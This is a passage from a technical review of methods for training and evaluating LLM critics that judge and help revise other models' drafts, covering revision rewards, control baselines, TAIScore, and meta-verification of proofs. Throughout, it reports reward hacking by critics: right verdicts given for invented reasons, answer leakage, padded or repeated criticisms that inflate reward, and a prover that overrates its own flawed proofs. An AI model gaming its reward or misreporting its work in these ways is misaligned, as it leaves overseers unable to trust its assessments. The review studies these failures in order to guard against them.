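| Untrained | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Verdict stage only | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| Both stages | 50.6% | 57.5% |

The untrained critic did harm. The verdict stage removed most of that harm, and the second stage brought most of the improvement. Across five sets of questions, training cut the share of right answers that the critic flagged from 12.9% to 4.6%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers flagged from 33.1% to 17.7%. The trained critic was still more useful because it interfered less with right answers. The counts of individual fixes are hard to reconcile with these figures. According to one table, for example, 25.5% of wrong answers were corrected, more than the critic flagged.

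On HotpotQA, the only dataset used for training, training the answering model further on the same data (50.5%) worked about as well as adding the critic (50.6%). Adding the critic worked better on Natural Questions, where further training of the answering model reached only 51.7%.

### What a correct verdict leaves unchecked

A verdict is a single yes or no, so a critic can reach the right one for bad reasons. Tang and colleagues found this in critics trained only by imitation. On AIME 2025, imitation raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revision raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many correct verdicts came from flawed reasoning, and the feedback was often vague or just restated the problem's requirements. Verdict accuracy was also a weak test here, because a critic that objected to every draft would have scored 85.6% if the drafts were a typical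 sample of the actor's answers.

A verdict reward is the same whether a critique of a wrong draft identifies the real error or invents one. It also doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, the critic after Stage I correctly judged a solution wrong, but its suggestion led the actor to another wrong answer. After Stage II, its advice led to the right one.

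The actor may be unable to repair its answer even when the critic's verdict is correct and its advice is sound. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, models that learned only that they were wrong could not repair their answers.

A revision can succeed even when the critic's verdict was wrong. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 600 of Critique-RL's critiques that had preceded a fix, along with the reference solutions, and asked it to assess them. It rated 93.3% of the critiques as high-quality and 96.2% of the verdicts as correct. All the drafts in this sample were wrong, so in the other 3.8%, about 23 critiques, the critic had failed to flag an error that the actor then fixed.

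## Testing whether the critique caused the improvement

An actor sometimes fixes a wrong draft even though the critic approved it, as happened with Critique-RL. It could perhaps have made many of its other corrections without the critique, because a second attempt often goes better whatever the critique says. A sound critique also sometimes fails because the actor can't carry it out. A score based only on the revision therefore credits the critique for improvements the actor would have made anyway and penalises good advice that was too hard to follow.

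Most papers report how much better the revision is than the draft. That gain has two parts:

gain over the draft = gain from revising without a critique + effect of the critique.

To separate the effect of the critique from the effect of revision itself, researchers need to have the same model revise the same draft without the critique. This comparison is especially important for essays, stories and reports, which have no answer key, so a language model usually has to judge whether the revision is better.

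### Rewarding revisions that a judge prefers

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extended the revision reward to tasks such as dialogue and summarisation. Their method, RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), rewards a critique by its *critique utility*, the probability that a judge prefers the revision to the draft. The actor reads the critique and writes five revisions. A 72-billion-parameter model compares each one with the draft twice, once in each order, and gives 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. The estimated utility is the average of the ten scores.

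RCO samples four critiques of each draft and trains the critic towards

p*(c) ∝ p(c) × exp(CU(c)/β),

where p(c) is the original critic's probability of writing critique c, CU(c) is its utility, and β is 0.1. If two critiques were equally likely before training and have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. As with the draft's score in SCoRe's bonus, the part of the utility that comes from the actor's unaided improvement is the same for every critique. It therefore doesn't bias the training towards any of them, but it leaves less room for critiques to differ.

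The reward can't show why a revision won. The critique may have identified a real flaw, or it may have prompted the actor to write something longer or tidier that the judge preferred. A low utility is just as ambiguous, because the critique may have been wrong or the actor may have been unable to follow it.

Yu and colleagues did test revision without a critique, which gives a baseline for their results. These are the figures for a 7-billion-parameter critic, averaged over five actors. GPT-4 made the preference judgements in the test, and the last two columns show accuracy on mathematics problems:

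| What the actor received | Revision preferred to draft (ties count half) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| Request to revise, no critique | 72.6% | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| Critique from the untrained critic | 70.8% | 48.9% | 19.7% |
| Critique from a critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.3% | 55.3% | 20.5% |
| Critique from the RCO critic | 81.1% | 64.3% | 24.2% |

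In all three columns, the untrained critic was worse than no critique, and RCO was better. On MATH, revisions gained 7.1 points over the drafts with RCO's critiques and 5.8 points without a critique. On GSM8K, revisions without a critique achieved just over half of RCO's gain. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, revisions scored 28.8% with RCO's critiques and 29.6% without a critique.

A strong actor can revise well enough on its own to leave little room for a critique to help. Revisions by LLaMA-3-70B, the strongest actor, had a preference score of 87.5% without a critique and 92.1% with one from the 7-billion-parameter RCO critic.

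The fourth row of the table comes from a critic that learned from a judge's preferences between critiques, without regard to the revisions. When people compared 200 pairs of critiques and the resulting revisions, their preferences between critiques also did not always match their preferences between revisions. They preferred critiques from an 8-billion-parameter RCO critic to those of the untrained LLaMA-3-70B by 50.5 points (66% to 15.5%, with the rest ties), but to those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by only 8.5 points. Yet the revisions made with RCO won by about 20 points in both comparisons.

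### Larger critics and larger actors

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, examined this gap by changing one model at a time. They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a collection of writing assignments in which an evaluator model scores the responses. In one set of comparisons, the same actor revised the same draft using a critique from either a smaller or a larger critic. In the other, a smaller and a larger actor revised the same draft using the same critique.

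A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision. It separately rated adherence after reading the revision. The averages below are on a ten-point scale:

| Change | Critique rating | Adherence | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger actor (four comparisons) | same critique | +1.29 | +0.39 |

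The larger critic received higher ratings in all five comparisons, but adherence fell in two of them. In one example, two critics assessed a martial-arts story that was supposed to draw on calligraphy. The 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the actor made most of them. The 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the actor adopted only scattered pieces of it, and adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic. Kim and colleagues picked this example because it fits the pattern. The average drop in adherence for that actor was much smaller, at 0.22.

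Larger critics had a small but not negligible effect on the final text. The effect was positive in every comparison. A gain of 0.09 on this scale equals 0.9 points on the 100-point scale that the paper uses for its main results, where the best trained critic gained 2.78 points.

The higher adherence of larger actors suggests that they followed the critiques more fully, but some of their extra improvement may have had nothing to do with the critiques. A 32-billion-parameter model that rewrites a 4-billion-parameter model's story will probably improve it even without a critique, and this analysis didn't include rewrites made without one.

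### TAIScore

Kim and colleagues wanted a reward that pays for a critique only if the actor used it and improved as a result. They call it TAIScore, for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- *Validity*: whether the critique is faithful to the draft, specific, important and actionable.
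- *Adherence*: whether the revision follows the critique.
- *Targeted gain*: whether the revision is better on the point that the critique raised.
- *Faithfulness*: whether the critique and the revision still fit the original instruction.

The judge writes the four diagnostics first, then gives a final score from 1 to 10 in the same response. Only the final score is used as the reward. The diagnostics can guide that score, but the judge decides how to weigh them instead of using a formula. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the critique is vague or the revision improved for unrelated reasons, and not to reward unnecessary length.

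The critic and the actor both start as Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B is the judge. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, the actor revises the draft once after each, and GRPO turns the four final scores into advantages. As in CTRL, every critique in a group faces the same draft and the same actor, so the advantages reflect the critiques and the luck of a single revision. Here is how that might work for a story, with invented scores:

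| Critique | What the actor does | TAIScore | Advantage | Outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a rival who matters to the ending | Adds one, and the ending improves | 9 | +1.60 | 1 |
| Asks for a redesign of the plot and symbolism | Adopts two of its suggestions | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for "more vivid" writing | Fixes a plot hole unprompted | 5 | −0.53 | 1 |
| Complains that a character is missing who is in fact there | Ignores this and tidies the prose | 4 | −1.07 | 1 |

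The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. An outcome-only reward, based on whether the revision is better than the draft, would be 1 for all four critiques, so the critic would learn nothing from this group.

TAIScore's judge is given only one revision per critique, so it has to guess what the actor would have done without that critique. If an actor nearly always strengthens the conclusion when it revises, a critic can do well on all four diagnostics by recommending a stronger conclusion, even if the recommendation had no effect. The reward also favors critiques that the actor can easily act on, so a critic might learn to leave out the most serious flaw if the actor can't repair it.

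### Taking the critique away

Kim and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment on the trained critic. Qwen3-8B revised the same WritingBench drafts, which scored 72.33 on average, under the same settings. Only the feedback differed, and the results include every revision, good or bad:

| Feedback given to the actor | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the response | 73.30 | +0.97 |
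| A generic critique, the same for every draft | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A TAIScore critique of a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The TAIScore critique of this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain needed no specific criticism (0.97/2.78 is 35%, and 1.01/2.78 is 36%). The matched critique gained 1.77 points more than the generic one. This is good evidence that its content mattered, because a critique in the same style written for another draft helped less than no critique.

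The mismatched critique is a poor baseline for measuring how much the matched critique helps. Its suggestions don't suit the draft, and an actor that tries to follow them may make the draft worse. Subtracting its result would credit the matched critique with 2.23 points, which overstates its contribution by nearly half a point.

Critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a model 15 times the size of the trained critic, raised the score by 1.49 points, but subtracting the gain made without a critique leaves only about half a point.

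The baseline for testing a critique depends on the task. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated sentences into a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. They either received feedback on the specific mistake or were told only that the translation was wrong and to try again. Across four models, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher with specific feedback.

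Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, broke feedback down further. They planted errors in good responses, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the responses with different amounts of help:

| Feedback | Planted errors fixed |
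|---|---|
| None | 49.2% |
| Says that there is a problem | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 80.8% |

The most detailed feedback raised the share of errors fixed by 31.6 points compared with no feedback. Flagging that there was an error accounted for 10.3 points of this gain, identifying the error added another 6.4, and supplying the repair accounted for the rest, almost half. A critic that supplies the repair can therefore look far more useful than one that only diagnoses the error, and a test without these intermediate levels of feedback can't distinguish the two.

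Critiques can also make the output worse. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), Liu, Tomori and colleagues had seven models translate parliamentary speeches and revise their translations. With critiques, the average quality score fell from 83.46 to 82.13. On a smaller sample, a second attempt without any critique raised scores by 0.39. Without this no-critique condition, a comparison of two critics might have made the less harmful one look helpful.

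Liu and colleagues also found that a critique's wording affects the revision even when the criticism stays nearly the same. They had a model write a short and a long version of each critique, telling it to keep the score, main issue and recommendation. Revisions scored 83.30 with the short versions and 80.67 with the long ones. Only 70 of 84 checked examples met a strict test of preserving the content. Still, the result suggests that a revision reward could improve a critic's results by teaching it to be brief, without improving its judgement of the drafts.

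A critique may need both an explanation and a suggested change to improve answers more than rewriting alone does. In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to score an answer on one criterion, explain the score, suggest a change and then rewrite the answer. It improved 73.5% of answers, while a version trained only to rewrite improved 62.4%. Versions without the explanation (60.5%) or without the suggestion (61.6%) did no better than rewriting alone. All versions saw the criterion, so even the rewriting-only model had a hint about what to look for. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the results, which makes the absolute figures less reliable than the comparison.

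### What the combined reward adds

Kim and colleagues trained two more critics, each with only part of the reward. The outcome-only critic received 1 if the judge preferred the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The judge didn't see the critique when making this comparison. The critique-only critic received the judge's average rating of its critique on six criteria, regardless of the revision.

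They compared the critics in immediate revision and as a source of training data for the actor. To train the actor, they paired drafts with revisions that a judge preferred and used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. The actor then wrote new responses without a critic. The last two columns come from HelloBench, which includes long creative texts, and DeepResearch-Gym, where the score is the percentage of expected points that a research report covers.

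| Critic | Gain from immediate revision | WritingBench, trained actor | HelloBench, creative texts | DeepResearch-Gym, points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, original actor | – | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93% |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | +1.49 | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46% |
| Critique-only reward | +1.90 | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19% |
| Outcome-only reward | +2.11 | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37% |
| TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21% |

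TAIScore came first in every column. It led the outcome-only reward by 0.67 points in immediate revision and by 0.33 after the actor's training. The standard deviations on WritingBench are about 0.1, but they come from repeated sampling of one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the critics.

The outcome-only reward may also have performed worse because it is coarse. In each round of data collection, the researchers kept 2,000 preferred revisions from 3,000 candidates, so at least two-thirds of the revisions beat their drafts. If the share were 90%, all four revisions in a GRPO group would win about 66% of the time, and the critic would learn nothing from those groups because their rewards would be identical. TAIScore has ten levels, so it can still distinguish between the critiques. Rating each revision's improvement on a ten-level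 scale, without showing the rater the critique, would test whether TAIScore did better because of attribution or because of its finer scale.

Two other comparisons are missing. The tables don't include critiques from Qwen3-8B before it was trained as a critic, so they don't show how much that training added. The researchers also didn't train an actor on preferred revisions written without a critique. Revisions written this way gained 0.97 points even before filtering, so training on the preferred ones might account for a good part of the 3.63 points that the actor gained with TAIScore.

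### Does the critic need to match the actor?

If a useful critique is one that the actor can act on, a critic should work best with the actor it trained with. Kim and colleagues tested this by training three critics from the same Qwen3-8B starting point, each with a different actor. They then used all three critics to create training data for Qwen3-8B.

| Actor used in the critic's training | Qwen3-8B's gain on WritingBench | Final score |
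|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |

The matched critic outscored the two mismatched critics by 0.88 and 1.34 points. Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, which reached 75.41, so training a critic with the wrong actor may remove the benefit of training.

But the matched actor was also the strongest of the three. A critic trained with a weaker actor may learn to suggest modest changes, which would make it less useful to any strong actor. Testing the critics on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B as well would show whether each actor does best with its own critic. If matching matters, a critic will become outdated as its actor improves. Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the actor, which raised the WritingBench score to 76.72.

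### The judge's influence

Because a model supplies the reward, a critic could learn to earn higher scores from that model without becoming more useful. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, using the same instructions as gpt-oss-120B. For 89.5% of the prompts, the two judges shared at least one top-scoring candidate. When both judges scored two candidates differently, they ranked the same one higher 77.9% of the time.

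Ties inflate the first figure, because if one judge gives all four candidates the same score, the two judges automatically count as agreeing. The second figure excludes ties, and the judges disagreed on more than one in five of the remaining pairs, compared with half if they had guessed. The critiques also came from Qwen3-8B, apparently before any training on this reward. Agreement could be lower for a critic trained for thousands of steps to produce what gpt-oss-120B scores highly.

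Other evaluators support the main result, though. The benchmarks use evaluators other than gpt-oss-120B, and three students compared responses to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with TAIScore critiques to the original actor on 42 prompts, with 5 ties and 3 losses. They also preferred it to the actor trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 35 prompts, with 7 ties, 7 losses and no majority on the remaining prompt. The students' preference was much clearer than the half-point difference in automatic scores. However, they didn't compare TAIScore with the outcome-only or critique-only reward, so their votes don't show that scoring the critique and revision together was better.

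Training can work even with a poor judge. Yu and colleagues repeated RCO with six different judges, using an 8-billion-parameter critic whose preference score was 75.8% before training. With five of the judges, the score rose to between 82.6% and 84.7%. One of the five was the untrained critic itself, which chose the better response only 69.7% of the time on a standard test of judges. With the sixth judge, which was right 54.2% of the time on that test, barely better than chance, the score rose only to 77.5%.

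Errors that several judges share are a bigger concern, because averaging and second opinions don't remove them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where a revision made with feedback fixed the planted error and a revision made without feedback did not. A strong judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, then compared the two without seeing the feedback. It preferred the corrected revision in only 54.6% of cases when Gemini-3-Flash had written the revisions, compared with 80.9% when Qwen3-8B had written them.

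The judge could spot the same kinds of error when the damaged response was otherwise identical to the original, choosing the original at least 96.6% of the time. Two separate revisions differ in many ways, so one wrong detail is easier to miss, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style. Gemini-3-Flash was also worse at judging errors it couldn't fix alone. When it judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

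A critique is most valuable when it points out something the actor would have missed, but a judge that misses the same thing will often fail to reward the critique. This is a serious problem for outcome-only rewards like RCO's.

Showing the judge the critique, as TAIScore does, should help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a judge that had the fix for the planted error to decide whether each revision had corrected it. The judge agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real conversations, where the feedback was less precise, kappa was only 0.24. TAIScore's judge has a harder task because the critique may be wrong. If the critic invents a plausible flaw and the actor revises the output to address it, the judge may credit both unless a separate check, called meta-verification, confirms that the flaw exists.

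### An agent's own failure and a similar one

A mismatched critique from a random draft is usually easy to tell apart from the real one, so a harder test uses feedback about a similar mistake. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, applied this test to models that revise their own written instructions after a failure. The model saw one question it had got wrong, its response and the correct answer, and then rewrote its instructions. The study measured whether the model answered a chosen target question correctly with the revised instructions.

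For each target, the model saw either the target's own failure, another failure from the same category of questions, or one from a different category. If the details of the feedback matter, seeing the target's own failure should lead to more repairs than seeing another from the same category.

| Agent | Extra repairs from seeing the target's own failure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +20.0 points | +8.5 to +31.8 |
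| Phi-4-mini | +6.7 points | −0.6 to +14.0 |
| Agent that writes programs using a helper library | −0.8 points | −5.3 to +3.6 |

Qwen3-4B clearly used the specific failure. The result for Phi-4-mini is not statistically significant, but its interval is wide enough to include a useful effect.

The third agent did use its feedback. Many of its failures came from the same few faults, such as reading only the first page of a customer's orders, so a similar failure revealed the fault just as well. Failures from another category led to far fewer repairs (6% to 17%, compared with 15% to 56%). A matched control can therefore hide the value of feedback when the matched case contains the same information.

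A placebo can also be too similar to the real feedback. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small agents tended to repeat a tool call they had just seen fail. Showing them a failed call that wasn't their own removed most of this effect. Some of it remained because both failed calls were altered versions of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

Repairing the target failure also didn't guarantee a better agent. In an earlier experiment in the same study, Qwen3-4B revised a short set of sound instructions. The revisions repaired the failure the model had seen in 14 of 27 cases (51.9%), compared with 27.4% for other failures. Yet average accuracy on all 180 questions fell by 19.0 points, because the revisions made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. Many of the revisions had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers. When the researcher moved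 that line to where the model couldn't edit it in the later experiment, accuracy on new questions stayed within about a point of the original.

The same study examined public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code after failing a task. Of 145 modifications, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance if that failure had made no difference. The agents' scores still rose over time, and simulations showed that keeping the best of many undirected changes could produce a similar rise. Rong He also cites a finding by Melcer and colleagues that automatic methods for improving prompts work about as well with deliberately wrong feedback. A system can therefore improve by generating and selecting revisions even if the criticism contributes nothing.

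### Controls for a critic study

A convincing study would have the same frozen actor revise the same drafts under several conditions, with the same settings and number of attempts:

| Compare the trained critic's critique with | To find out |
|---|---|
| No critique, and a fixed generic critique | How much comes from a second attempt |
| A critique from the same model before training | How much the training added |
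| A critique of another draft with a different mistake of the same kind | Whether the critique fits this draft |
| A bare statement that the draft is wrong | Whether the advice adds anything to the verdict |
| The same critique without any solution it gives away | How much comes from answer leakage |
| The same points at another length | Whether the form of the critique explains the gain |

The actor should write several revisions in each condition, because a single revision may succeed or fail by luck. When the actor is told only that a draft is wrong, that statement should be based on the trained critic's verdict rather than the answer key, which could give the actor information the critic doesn't have.

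Where an answer key or tests exist, researchers should separately count the wrong answers that revision corrected and the correct answers it made wrong, in every condition. Elsewhere, people or a judge not used in training should directly compare a revision written with the critique to one written without it. Comparing each revision only with the draft can hide the difference between them when both improve on it. The judges should also check whether the flaw named in the critique remains, since an overall preference can miss it.

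When a method trains the actor on revisions, the comparison should include an actor trained on the same number of revisions written without critiques and filtered in the same way. Some differences are only a few tenths of a point, such as TAIScore's lead over the outcome-only reward after the actor is trained. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether differences this small are larger than the variation between runs.

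## Checking whether the critique itself is true

A critique can improve the final answer without identifying what was wrong with the draft. A critic can therefore earn full reward it doesn't deserve, either by giving the right verdict for invented reasons or by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer (*answer leakage*).

Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price. The draft adds 20% to $80 and answers $96. The right answer is $100, because the shop took 20% off the original price, which makes $80 four fifths of it. Here are three possible critiques:

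| Critique | Verdict reward | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect. 20% of $80 is $18, so the total should be $98." | 1 | 0 if the actor follows the advice |
| "Incorrect. The original price was $100." | 1 | 1 if the actor copies the answer |
| "Incorrect. The 20% refers to the original price, not to $80." | 1 | 1 if the actor can do the rest |

Only the third critique identifies the real error. The first reports an arithmetic mistake that doesn't exist and still earns the full verdict reward. The second identifies no error, but it is the most reliable way to earn a revision reward because the actor only has to copy a number. Adding the two rewards, as Critique-RL does, doesn't solve this, since the second critique earns both in full.

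Leakage is harmless if you only want the right answer. But a critic that relies on leakage is a second solver. It has little to offer on problems it can't solve, and its reward isn't evidence that it can find mistakes in another model's work.

Critiques that reach the correct verdict often give bad reasons for it. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students check a 72-billion-parameter model's critiques of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but nearly a third of the critiques with correct verdicts were poor, for example because they missed the real error or marked a correct step as wrong.

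*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found the same problem in models that compare two responses and pick the better one. When the models chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed 26% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter judge's 44% of the time. The models seldom reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning on mathematics problems, where a number is much harder to guess than a choice between two options.

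### Meta-verification of proofs

The problem is especially serious for mathematical proofs, which are judged on their reasoning and may have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the flaws it finds and then gives the proof a score s′: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. For training data, they collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

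In the first version, a correctly formatted critique earned

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score. An exact match earns 1 and a score that is one level off earns 0.5. Nothing in the formula depends on the listed flaws, so the verifier could give a bad proof its correct score of 0, justify this with a gap that doesn't exist, and receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues' solution was *meta-verification*, a second check on whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, with the same kind of reward as before. Finally, they continued training the verifier with

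format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating,

where the format term is 1 if the critique has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with invented reasons can now earn no reward, and a convincing list of flaws can't make up for a wrong score. Averaging penalizes these failures less. The critique-only reward from Kim and colleagues averages six ratings, only one of which directly measures whether the critique is grounded in the draft. A critique that invents a flaw could still score well for being specific, actionable and constructively worded.

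On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that the verifier learned to give better reasons for similar verdicts. However, the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward. Testing on new proofs rules out memorisation, but the verifier may still have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier overrates.

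Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier critiques each proof many times, and every critique that reports a flaw is then upheld or rejected by a vote across several meta-verifications. If enough of the critiques that give the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is upheld, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

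This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Its weakness is that if the verifier missed a flaw every time, the faulty proof would enter the training data labelled as perfect, and the next verifier would learn to approve it.

### Rewarding a prover for admitting its mistakes

Shao and colleagues also trained a model to write proofs, and it had its own form of rubber-stamping. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

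0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the prover gives itself, and the meta-verification covers the prover's assessment. These are the highest rewards it can earn in different cases:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
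| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If a proof fails, the prover earns up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. The prover still has no reason to fail on purpose, because a sound proof earns at least 0.76 even if the prover assesses it badly. A prover that finds a flaw does best by repairing it before submitting the proof.

The trained prover could also revise its proofs over several rounds, stopping when it gave itself a perfect score. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts, up to eight. They also ran 32 separate revision chains for each problem. The proofs that the prover rated highest were clearly better than average, so its ratings did reflect proof quality to some degree.

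The verifier judged those results, but human experts assessed the proofs from a larger search. They found that the system fully solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and usually identified real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete. That search started from 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, so its success doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed.

### Matching claimed errors to expert annotations

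A meta-verifier can check a critique more easily when it is given an expert's findings. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians annotate 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The mathematicians recorded the first fatal error and any smaller, repairable errors before it. If they had stopped at the first error of any kind, they would often have recorded a slip in notation instead of the flaw that invalidated the proof.

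An off-the-shelf model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with these annotations and doesn't judge the proof again. A claimed error counts as a match only if it concerns the same step, gives materially the same reason, and has support in the text of the proof. The critique then receives one of four scores:

- 1.0 for a correct verdict on a sound proof, or for finding all the relevant errors in a faulty one without any material false claims
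- 0.75 for finding the main error but missing smaller ones or adding a few minor false claims
- 0.5 for rejecting a faulty proof for largely wrong reasons
- 0 for a wrong verdict.

The comparison agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

Kong and colleagues used the same scores as a reward for training a 35-billion-parameter verifier. A critique with an invented reason loses half the reward, whereas under Shao and colleagues' formula it can lose all of it. If one of four critiques rejects a faulty proof for an invented reason and the other three approve the proof, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the first critique an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect critique would have got in its place. GRPO discourages invented reasons only when better critiques appear in the same group. But partial credit gives the verifier something to learn from before it can explain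 errors properly.

Kong and colleagues tested the stages of training on 94 held-out proofs. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so a verifier can't score well by approving or rejecting everything:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
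| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More annotated proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired, correct proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Proof accepted only if eight checks all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

All of these figures measure verdicts. Rewarding the reasons increased the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected by 4.8 percentage points. There were 94 proofs in total, so this amounts to fewer than five more rejections even if all of them were invalid. Shao and colleagues saw no such improvement in verdicts. The largest gain came from adding correct proofs to training data that had consisted mostly of faulty ones.

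A test that scores only the verdict can overstate how well a model critiques proofs. On the full set of annotated proofs, the 11 models that Kong and colleagues tested rejected an average of 57.5% of the invalid proofs. When the researchers also scored the reasons, the average score fell to 45.2%. A correct rejection loses at most half its credit for bad reasons, so at least two-fifths of the correct rejections must have missed a relevant error or added a false one. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

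Human annotations are particularly useful when the meta-verifier is a general-purpose model with no special training. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested two ways of checking them automatically. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether each critique was right, its answers matched the labels 49% of the time. When it compared the critique's main points with a human-written critique of the same responses, agreement rose to 86%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. The sample is small, but the gap is large for both models.

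### Finding more flaws and inventing more

A critic that is more willing to object will usually find more real flaws but also invent more. OpenAI studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. They knew of at least one real flaw in each program because they had planted it.

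OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's Mistakes with GPT-4* reports that CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, and that contractors preferred its critiques. But longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. This trade-off remained, but the researchers could set how aggressively the system looked for problems by generating many candidate critiques and using a scoring model to choose among them. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than the model did by itself.

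A reward that counts only the flaws found pushes a critic towards one end of this trade-off. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their critic for *recall*, the share of a human reviewer's points that it also made. An extra point can raise recall but never lower it, so the critic learned to make far too many points. Its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the critic's points that match the human's. The critic earned a bonus if it chose correctly between the two responses and its F1 score was above 0.5. This worked at first, but late in training the critic began repeating the same criticism. Its responses became extremely long and its reward for critiques rose, while its choices between responses got worse.

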